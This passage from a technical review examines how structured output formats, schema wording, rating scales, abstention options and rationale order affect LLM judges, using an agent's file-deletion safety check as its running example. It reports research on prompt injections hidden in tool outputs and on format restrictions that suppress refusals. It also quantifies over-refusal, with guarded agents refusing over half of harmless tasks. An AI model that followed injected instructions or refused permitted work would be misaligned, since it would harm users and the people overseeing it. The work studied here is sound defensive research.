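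Finally, Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and reported small gains from structure, from 77% to 78% on math, 73% to 77% on last letters, and 41% to 44% on swapped objects. The last-letters test had 150 questions, so the four-point gain is six questions, which is too few to establish an improvement but does rule out a collapse to 8%. Both last-letters scores come from a prompt that asks for JSON, so the difference between them shows the effect of enforcing the format, whereas Tam and colleagues had mostly measured the effect of asking for it.

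### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Later experiments separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download) on math, science and logic questions. The models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 54.3% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking therefore lowered accuracy by about five points and enforcing lowered it by another two, while the share of valid outputs rose from 65% to 96%.

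Three newer models available only through an API, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did slightly better on average when asked for a format than when answering in free text. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt them much. But GPT-5.4-nano's math score fell 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, another way of labeling fields. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, handled the same XML prompt well.

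Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested enforcement alone on a different kind of task, extracting facts from transcripts of meetings. They gave three models the schema in the prompt and then ran them with and without enforcement on 115 transcripts. Value accuracy is the share of fields with exactly the right value:

| Model | Value accuracy, prompted → enforced | Valid outputs, prompted → enforced |
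|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.237 → 0.270 | 86.0% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.190 → 0.212 | 77.3% → 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.180 → 0.173 | 86.9% → 80.8% |

The changes in accuracy range from −0.007 to +0.033, and most of that comes from the scoring, which gives an invalid output zero on every field. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives a rough accuracy for valid outputs alone. With enforcement, it goes from 0.276 to 0.282 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.246 to 0.244 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.207 to 0.214 for GPT-5.4. Enforcement therefore changed the number of valid outputs but had almost no effect on their accuracy. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid outputs with enforcement, and the researchers don't explain why.

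Comparing only average scores can also make an effect of the instructions look like an effect of the format. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for distinguishing causes from associations. The researchers ran GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Judging by average scores, structure sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. The causal analysis showed no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and in three of the other five the effect also depended on the instructions. This doesn't prove that the format had no effect in the 43, but large losses like those of GPT-3.5 don't seem typical of GPT-4o.

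### Valid output with a wrong answer

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the schema allows the right answer. Let $p$ be the model's probability of writing the right answer without the mask. At each token of that answer, some share of the probability belongs to allowed tokens, and $Z$ is the product of these shares. With the mask, the probability becomes

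$$q(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{Z} \ge p(\text{right})$$

because $Z$ is at most 1.

The proof is correct, but it treats an unusable answer as no better than a wrong one. Suppose the item in the earlier example, where masking turned "unclear" into "unsafe", is safe. Masking raises the chance of the right verdict from 40% to 44%, as the proof requires, but it also raises the chance of a wrong one from 5% to 56%. Software can catch an "unclear" answer and refer it to a person, but it will act on "unsafe".

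Ray measured how often this happens in very small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 synthetic problems: two-step arithmetic, last-letter tasks, tracking who holds a key, true-or-false logic, and producing arguments for a calendar tool. In one condition Ray requested JSON in the prompt, and in the other the decoder enforced a schema with only an answer field.

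| Share of all outputs | Prompted JSON | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |

Validity rose from 61.5% under prompted JSON to 100%, while answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The number of right answers that software could use barely changed, because many of the right answers under prompted JSON were in broken objects. The main change was that nearly all the detectable failures became wrong answers in valid JSON, which a developer who monitored only validity would have missed.

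These models were poor at the tasks in any format. On the true-or-false questions, they got 37% right with prompted JSON and 33% with the schema, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The results therefore show how errors can change form, but they are weak evidence of how often a capable judge would err. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, did better, but its score still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

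The calendar test is more striking because the model could do the task. When the prompt asked for JSON, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 91.5% of 200 meeting requests into correct calendar objects. With the schema enforced, it got 48.0% right. All the objects in both conditions were valid. All 104 failures under the schema had a wrong duration, and the only other errors were wrong topics in two of them.

Something besides masking probably contributed to this. If the model already writes valid objects every time, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens changes nothing, and at temperature 0 the model should return the same objects. The decoder may have forced one field order, as many do, whereas a validator accepts any order. It may also have required unusual spacing or blocked the tokens the model would normally use for the number. Ray doesn't identify the cause, so the result is best read as a warning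 about one combination of model, schema and decoder.

Ray summarizes the losses in a measure called the constraint tax:

$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\ \text{accuracy with prompted JSON} - \text{accuracy with enforced schema})$$

The measure can't fall below zero, so any gain appears as zero. One of the three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with the schema. Its valid outputs rose by 53.2 points and its valid wrong answers by 37.4, so its valid right answers must have risen by 15.8. The table of taxes lists this gain as 0.0, with a note that the constraint helped. The other two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, lost 6.1 and 12.6 points.

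Averaging the three taxes gives a loss of 6.2 points, but the true average loss is 1.0. Clipping can also make random variation look like a loss. If a schema had no effect, but half the models happened to score three points higher and the other half three points lower, the average tax would be 1.5 points.

### Why accuracy falls

**Parse failures.** Some studies count an answer as wrong if it breaks the format. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school math when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it. The model could do the math, but only 0.2% of its unenforced outputs passed the format check, which rejects even a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code block. Scoring format errors as wrong answers can make enforcement seem to help the model's judgment far more than it does.

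The same problem can make asking for JSON look harmful. In the 2024 comparison, Claude 3 Haiku's math score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with prompted JSON, but 60% of its JSON outputs failed to parse. GPT-3.5 lost its 27 points with almost no parse failures. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points on competition math with an automatic answer checker, but only 6.6 points when the grader was a language model that could recognize equivalent answers. So parsing explains part of the loss in some experiments, but not all of it.

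**The wording of the prompt can change accuracy a lot.** Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the last-letters task in enforced JSON in Kurt's test, but only 2% in a similar test by Nguyen and colleagues. Kurt's prompt included a worked example with four names, in exactly the form the schema required, while the other prompt had no example. The decoder enforced JSON in both tests, so enforcement can't explain the 75-point gap, though the tests may also have differed in ways other than the prompt.

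Tam and colleagues found something similar when they asked for JSON without specifying the fields. GPT-3.5's math score rose from 49% to 75%, close to its score in free text, and Llama's rose from 49% to 65%. But better prompts don't always solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues added the schema or worked examples to the prompt, most of the loss remained.

Models tend to write less when they answer in a structure, which may leave them less room to reason. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-text and structured answers to the same question, and the structured answer was shorter in 71% of pairs. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong in a structure. Where the format changed the length most, in either direction, more than 40% became wrong. Some of these answers would have changed even without the structure, because the models ran at temperature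 1 and answered each question only once per condition.

Letting models reason before they give a structured answer also restores much of the accuracy. When the six open-weight models answered in free text and then reformatted it in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-call method and worsened in two. Hidden reasoning before the structured answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. In Ray's arithmetic problems, where the schema had no room for working, the share of correct answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

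Nguyen and colleagues also compared reasoning inside a JSON field with reasoning in free text before a JSON answer. The decoder enforced the JSON in both cases, so parse failures can explain little of any difference between them. The percentages below are for joining the last letters of four names and of eight names.

| Model | Four names, inside JSON | Four names, before JSON | Eight names, inside JSON | Eight names, before JSON |
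|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 71.0 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 75.5 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 92.8 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3 | 95.7 | 81.1 | 83.9 |

The accuracy gap is small for the largest model and widens for the smaller Qwen3.5 models when the task gets harder. Qwen3-8B was an exception. It did slightly better inside JSON with four names but worse with eight.

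Llama 3 8B lost far more accuracy than Qwen3.5-2B despite being larger, so size isn't the only difference that matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also concludes that the same structured prompt can leave a strong model unaffected and severely harm a weaker one. Training matters too. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models, the kind a developer would normally use as a judge, often got worse at tasks that required writing text. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

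### Short classifications

Restricting a model to a few labels seems to cause almost no loss of accuracy when the judgment takes one step. Nguyen and colleagues had four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative, using the same prompt with and without a mask that allowed only those two words. Three models scored the same both ways, and the fourth went from 94.6% to 94.8% with the mask. The models already followed the instruction without the mask, so adding it changed little.

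Restricting the answer can help when a model picks the right category but doesn't name it in a form the software accepts. This may partly explain why Gemini's diagnosis score doubled in JSON mode. In Ray's true-or-false problems, the share of answers that were both correct and in a valid format rose from 27.2% to 33.3% under the schema, although the models got slightly fewer answers right when format was ignored.

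Asking for a format can still shift a one-word answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares the free choices models made, such as naming a tree, in prose and in a data format. With the format, their answers moved toward the most common choice. The average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, though only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually. The questions had no right answers, so the test doesn't show a loss of accuracy, but a judge's answers on borderline cases might shift in a similar way.

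A developer whose judge labels short messages therefore has little reason to avoid an enforced schema out of concern for average accuracy. But the studies cover sentiment, diagnosis, stereotypes and simple logic, and they don't report separate rates of false approvals and false blocks.

### Judgments that take several steps

The deletion judge has to work out what the user asked for, what the directory contains and whether a copy exists, and then combine these facts. This is more like the math and logic tasks than like sorting film reviews, so a schema with little room for reasoning could well make the judge less accurate. The risk is greatest with a small open-weight model that has no hidden reasoning.

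The evidence supports letting such a judge reason freely and enforcing the schema only on its final answer. This uses extra tokens and sometimes requires a second call, which can introduce errors when it copies the answer. With a recent commercial model that reasons before it answers, the gain may be too small to outweigh these drawbacks.

No published test seems to have compared free text with JSON on the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable model in the enforcement tests above is GPT-5.4, which extracted facts from 115 transcripts with its reasoning turned off. Newer models have generally lost less accuracy than older ones, so large losses on simple schemas would be surprising. It is unknown whether the same holds for long, difficult risk judgments.

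## Do the words and options in the schema change the verdict?

A schema contains text that the model can read. This version of the deletion judge's risk field includes a description:

```json
"risk": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"],
  "description": "Medium means that a backup of the files exists."
}
```

When the provider copies the schema into the prompt, the model reads the field's name and description as well as its type and allowed values, which are all a program needs to check the output. The model also has to write the name, as in `"risk": "`, before it can write a value. The schema is therefore a second set of instructions, often in a different file from the first.

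### Field names

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tests the effect of changing only a field's name. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, solved math problems under an enforced schema with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field's name was either "steps" or a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show all its reasoning. On school math, the longer name made five models more accurate and two less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60% to 48%.

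The losses may have occurred because the prompt still called the field "steps" while the decoder made the model write the longer name. When the prompt used the longer name too, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68%, and six of the seven models beat their original scores. On a harder set of problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

The longer name included instructions on how to reason, unlike a name such as "risk". The experiment didn't test whether a judge would deny more deletions if the field were called "danger".

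### Definitions in the prompt and in the schema

A description in the schema can contain whole rules. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) opens with a classifier that kept putting short keywords into a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the category's definition in the schema didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did.

To measure this, Lin designed a task that models could solve only with the definitions. The models had to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of the argument: a conclusion and then a reason, a reason and then a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, or a reason with the conclusion left unstated. "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." belongs to the first category. Each category had 12 messages and an invented label (tomil, varek, selmo or drava), so the labels gave no clue. Without definitions,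 nine of the ten configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, apparently because it used only two of the labels and happened to match them to the right categories.

The ten configurations came from six OpenAI and Anthropic models, four of which ran both with and without reasoning before the answer. Each configuration went through the messages five times per condition, in a new order each time. Lin put the same definitions in the system prompt, the user's prompt or the schema. In a conflict condition, the system prompt had the right definitions, but the schema gave each label the definition of another. The table shows the percentage of correct labels:

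| Model | Reasoning | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Right in system prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
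| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 97.9 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 11 to 13 points lower with the definitions in the schema than in the system prompt. They scored lowest, at 75% and 68%, with the definitions in the user's prompt. For the other configurations, the schema and the system prompt worked about equally well.

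In the conflict condition, a judge that ignored the schema would keep its system-prompt score, and one that followed the schema perfectly would score zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7%, far below guessing, so it must have mostly applied the schema's definitions. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, although it had done equally well with the definitions in either place. Wrong definitions in the schema barely affected GPT-4.1, which had also made poorer use of correct ones there. A developer therefore can't tell from a good score with consistent instructions which text the judge would follow if the two diverged.

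The test has 48 messages, so each is worth about two points, and GPT-4.1's placement gap is six messages. Lin's margins of error, nearly all below 1.5 points, cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same messages. A different set of 48 could move most of the scores below the ceiling by another 4 to 7 points. The placement gaps are therefore only suggestive, but the conflict results are much firmer, since Haiku's score fell by about 22 messages and GPT-5.5's by about 13.

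These results may not carry over to risk verdicts. They come from a single task with invented labels, so the models had only the definitions to rely on. Words like "high" and "deny" have ordinary meanings, which probably limit how much a wrong description can change a model's verdict. When Lin tried tasks with several fields, placement had no reliable effect. Even in the single-field task, placement mattered less than adding a required reasoning field before the label.

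Real conflicts are also usually milder than a complete swap. Suppose the deletion judge's developers change the system prompt to class any deletion from a shared disk as high risk, with or without a backup. Nobody updates the schema description, which still classes files with a backup as medium. When the agent proposes to delete a colleague's backed-up folder from the shared disk, both rules apply. A judge that gives weight to the schema could answer "medium" and then "approve", and a developer who checked the system prompt would find nothing wrong there.

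Lin didn't test descriptions that are merely out of date, so it's unknown how often this would happen. Developers can easily avoid the problem by generating both the prompt and the schema from one set of definitions. They can also run Lin's two main conditions on their own model, which takes fewer than 100 calls.

Adding detail to the instructions can change the kind of error a judge makes even if its accuracy stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models check 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the reference answers and return a verdict in JSON. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long prompt that had detailed instructions and examples, while accuracy barely changed. Each judge made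 about 21 errors, so wrongly accepted answers fell from roughly 17 to 11, and wrongly rejected ones rose by a similar number.

In a safety check, the same shift would produce fewer false approvals but more false blocks. The long prompt also added a reasoning procedure, so the definitions may not have made the judges stricter. The verdicts counted as correct came partly from a vote among the judges themselves.

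### What "medium" means

Without a description, the deletion judge has to interpret "medium", which could mean a moderate loss, a small chance of a severe loss, or uncertainty about the risk. These meanings call for different decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested how much a rating depends on the label that stands for it. Ten leading models rated 200 sentences from film reviews twice, once with 1 as very negative and 5 as very positive, and once with the numbers reversed. Each prompt explained the numbers and gave 25 rated examples, and the temperature was 0. Reversing the numbers still changed the meaning of some ratings for every model, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick.

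They then varied the prompt for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on several sets of reviews and social media posts. When they removed the explanation of the labels but kept the examples, the share of changed ratings rose by 49 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than four points, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen little reason to define the labels.

Letters behaved much like numbers. With words as labels, the share of changed ratings rose by 60 points, while accuracy rose by one. This doesn't show that words make worse labels, because reversing the labels is a different test for words than for numbers. "Very negative" already has a fixed meaning, while the number 5 has none until the prompt assigns one. Since accuracy didn't fall, the large increase in changed ratings may be due more to the test than to the judge.

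Going from five levels to three raised accuracy by 25 points and lowered the share of changed ratings by 16 points. Some of the accuracy gain comes from a guess being more likely to be right with three options.

The range of a numeric scale can also change the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a 0–100 range. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score the same answer got on a 0–5 scale. Across a slightly larger set of tasks, the share was 20% for tasks that call for judgment, such as rating writing, and 12% for tasks with checkable answers, such as math.

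Scores changed most when the scale had unusual endpoints. After conversion to 0–100, 16% of the scores given on a scale from 6 to 7 differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 82% did. One likely reason is that the judge gives a very good answer a round 7, which converts to 100 on the 6–7 scale but only 80 on the 6.2–7.2 scale. If the software blocks every action that scores above a fixed threshold, a change like this can reverse the verdict.

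The clearest example for harmful content comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose ten models also rated the toxicity of 521 sentences on four scales. They converted the results to a 1–7 scale and compared them with ratings from people. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but a judge may read 0 as "neutral" and choose it instead, and 0 converts to 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that defined the points of the scale reduced the problem. Among the other three scales, the choice of scale made a difference of only 0.07 points on average.

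A finer scale adds less information than its number of options suggests. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers to select training data for other models. The judges used some numbers so much more than others that a 0–100 scale carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. A yes-or-no verdict left answers tied for the top score on more than three quarters of the prompts. Ties are a problem when choosing the best of several answers, but a judge that only approves or denies deletions doesn't need to rank the ones it approves.

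Researchers disagree about which scale is best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results from 0–1 and 0–100 than from their two coarser scales, which included the troublesome −3 to 3. For the deletion judge, defining the three levels probably matters more than replacing them with numbers.

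### When none of the options fits

A schema with only "approve" and "deny" has no place for "I can't tell", and masking shifts that answer's probability to the two allowed options. A restricted format can also suppress refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared two answer formats on a safety benchmark. Two models with 8 billion parameters declined a substantial share of the questions when they could answer freely, but almost none when they had to answer with a letter. A safety score from one format therefore may not hold in another. The models were answering questions, not judging actions, so the result doesn't show that a judge limited to a fixed list of verdicts would approve more.

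The obvious fix is to add an option such as "uncertain", but models may choose it too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three small commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 20 points on average. The models chose an unrelated word such as "Triangular" almost as often when it replaced "Unknown", so they were partly reacting to having a third option, whatever it was called. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on multiple-choice questions that already had four options.

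Ling and colleagues conclude that this is a bias and not an inability to answer, because the models got about 66% of the same questions right once the option was removed. But random guessing would get 50% right, so a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random would score 66% by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. A judge that can approve a deletion might be right to abstain when it would otherwise have to guess.

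Judges can also use the option too rarely. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave fact-checking judges four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". The prompt described conflicting evidence in detail, told the judges not to choose "supported" or "refuted" when they found it, and gave three examples. On 150 claims that a benchmark labels as conflicting, four individual judges still chose one of those two verdicts in 21% to 48% of cases, and a panel of three did so in 19%.

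One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caution about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel still returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked the judges in a separate call whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of them identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had given a one-sided verdict. Nobody has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, though, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may be defensible.

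The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither predicts how often the deletion judge would answer "uncertain". To find out, a developer needs some test cases that the judge should be able to decide and some that nobody could decide from the information given.

A middle option can also have a more specific meaning than "uncertain". Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. The label therefore describes the message rather than the judge's doubt, and each developer can decide whether to block such messages.

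For an agent's actions, the middle option can request a change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a judge called Tri-Guard to answer proceed, update or refuse. "Update" sends the agent an explanation of the problem so that it can propose a safer action, which the judge then checks again. They tested it on harmless tasks in which an attacker had hidden a malicious instruction in the data that the agent's tools returned. The table gives averages over four agents, in percent:

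| Judge | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 41.5 | 3.6 |
| TS-Guard, an earlier judge with a two-way verdict | 4.0 | 24.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three options, untrained | 5.4 | 26.5 | 53.2 |
| Tri-Guard, the same model after training | 7.8 | 72.7 | 16.1 |

Offering the third option to an untrained model achieved little. The model stopped most attacks, but the agents refused about as often as with the two-way judge, and most users didn't get their task done. With a trained model, the agents completed nearly three times as many tasks. The experiment has no two-way judge trained on the same data, so it can't separate the effect of the third option from that of the training.

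Tri-Guard also let slightly more attacks through than the untrained model. The gap was wider when the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, where 13.0% of attacks succeeded against Tri-Guard and 5.6% against the untrained model. If the deletion judge could answer "revise", the agent might make a backup and then delete `results_old` safely. But the judge would then have to check a second proposal, and could wrongly approve it.

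## Should the reasons come before the verdict or after it?

The deletion judge's schema puts the reason before the decision. A developer could swap the two fields without changing any description or option, and the software would run as before. But the model would then generate its decision without the written reason in its context.

### What each order allows

Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the rationale and $v$ the verdict. The two orders are

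$$\text{reason first:}\quad r \sim p(r \mid x), \quad v \sim p(v \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{verdict first:}\quad v \sim p(v \mid x), \quad r \sim p(r \mid x, v)$$

Only a rationale that comes first can affect the verdict.

Take some invented numbers. Asked for a decision straight away, the judge gives "deny" a probability of 0.45, so at temperature 0 it approves. Asked for a reason first, it notes in 60% of calls that nothing shows a copy of the results exists, and then denies with probability 0.95. In the other 40% it writes that the user needs space and the folder is marked old, and then denies with probability 0.10. Its overall chance of denying is

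$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

This would equal 0.45 if both orders used the same joint distribution over reasons and verdicts. But the model predicts the verdict from different text in each order, and its predictions need not agree.

A rationale can also mislead. The judge writes only one rationale per call, and if it's the one about disk space, the chance of a denial drops from 0.45 to 0.10. In this example, either rationale turns a slight preference into a strong one, which also affects how well the token probability measures the judge's confidence.

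If the verdict comes first, the model writes an explanation that plausibly follows it. After "approve" it will probably mention disk space, and after "deny" it will probably mention the missing copy. Both explanations would sound reasonable, but neither would show how the model reached its decision. Asking for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the request is part of the prompt.

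When a model produces hidden reasoning $h$ before its output, the verdict comes from $p(v \mid x, h)$ even if the verdict is the first field. Swapping the fields then only determines whether the model writes a second, visible rationale before the verdict.

### Adding a reasoning field

The largest gains from writing reasons first come from Lin's message-sorting test. With the category definitions in the schema, Lin compared a schema that had only a label field with one that also required a reasoning field before the label. The table shows the percentage of correct labels:

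| Model | Hidden reasoning | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7 | 99.2 |

The gains range from 15 to 24 points, or about 7 to 11 of the 48 messages. The other five configurations already scored 98% or more without the field.

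The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most surprising. Turning on hidden reasoning didn't raise its score, but adding the field did, whether hidden reasoning was on or off. Lin suggests that the field helps by organizing the relevant information, not only by giving the model more room to compute. Alternatively, the model may have done little hidden reasoning on such short messages, while the required field made it compare each message with the definitions. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

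None of the conditions put the reasoning after the label, so the experiment shows only that writing reasons beat writing none on this task. If a rationale after the label had produced similar gains, they would have come from the changed instructions, since text written after the label could not have affected it.

### Three formats for the same judgment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared both orders. They used medical and scientific questions that each come with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". The judge read a question, an answer and one criterion, and returned a JSON object with a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer met the criterion. One version of the prompt asked for the explanation first, another asked for the verdict first, and a third asked for a verdict with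 the explanation field left empty.

The judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Two other small models wrote the answers. Two judges, two answer writers and two subjects made eight settings.

A majority vote of three larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, decided which verdicts counted as correct. Accuracy therefore means agreement with other models, one of which is from the same family as one of the judges.

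Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy of the three formats in five of the eight settings. This is weak evidence, because if the formats were equally good and the settings independent, a given format would have the highest accuracy in five or more of them about 9% of the time.

Putting the verdict before the rationale instead of after it also changed the direction of the errors, raising the true positive rate and lowering the true negative rate. In this study, "positive" means that the answer meets a desirable criterion or avoids a fault listed in the rubric, whereas in most safety classifiers it would mean that the judge found harm. The verdict-first judges therefore gave answers credit more often, both when they deserved it and when they didn't. The same shift in the deletion judge would mean fewer false blocks and more false approvals, though this experiment had no harmful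 actions to approve.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B check whether each rationale supported its verdict. In seven of the eight settings, rationales written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before it. This is expected, because a model that has already written "true" will tend to write reasons for "true". High agreement between rationale and verdict therefore doesn't show that the reasons led to the verdict, or that the verdict was right.

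Two further tests measured stability. In the first, the judge evaluated every item five times, and the format without a rationale gave the most repeatable verdicts. Sampling a rationale before the verdict adds a source of variation, so that format could be expected to give less repeatable verdicts. A rationale written after the verdict cannot affect it, so any difference in repeatability between the verdict-first format and the one without a rationale must come from the prompt's wording or chance.

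The second test added an instruction to be either strict or lenient about the evidence. Verdict-first judgments changed least in seven of the eight settings. Zhang and colleagues count this as robustness, which makes sense when the instruction's strictness or leniency is unintended. But a developer who deliberately tells a judge to be stricter would want the verdicts to change, and a judge that writes a rationale first can apply the new threshold before it decides.

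The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards to train the two answer writers, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. Verdict-first judging produced the best average score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. It did so in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B, the weaker judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. One explanation Zhang and colleagues offer is that a weak judge often writes an inaccurate rationale, which then makes its verdict less accurate.

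Counting wins can mislead, as it would in a follow-up that used Qwen2.5-7B as both judge and answer writer. Verdict-first judging beat rationale-first on three of four benchmarks, but only by 0.001 to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lost by 0.035 on the fourth, so its average was slightly lower.

### Models that learned to reason

Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked five open-weight models to assign texts to school grades or reading levels. They used three collections of English texts and one of Slovene schoolbooks. A decoder restricted the answer to the allowed levels throughout, so badly formed labels can't explain the differences. The models worked in four ways:

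- In the direct format, the model returned only a level.
- In elicited reasoning, it wrote a JSON object with an analysis and then a level.
- In native reasoning, it used the separate reasoning channel it had learned in training and then gave a level.
- In the two-pass format, it wrote an analysis in one call and read it in a second call that returned the level.

The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the official levels that penalizes distant misses more than near ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Each value is an average over the four collections, using prompts without worked examples. The table leaves out the fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, because it always produces some reasoning and so has no true direct format.

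| Model | Direct | Elicited | Two-pass | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.48 | – | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.30 | – | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Phi-4 and Gemma 3 have no native reasoning mode, and writing an analysis first barely changed their scores. The other two models gained a lot from native reasoning and somewhat less from the two-pass format. The benefit seems to depend on whether a model has learned to produce useful reasoning, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

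Native reasoning raised kappa by an average of 0.186 across prompts with zero to three examples per level. Elicited reasoning lowered it by an average of 0.027, and the two-pass format lowered it by 0.045. The study's abstract attributes significant improvements to prompted reasoning, but these results support that claim only for native reasoning.

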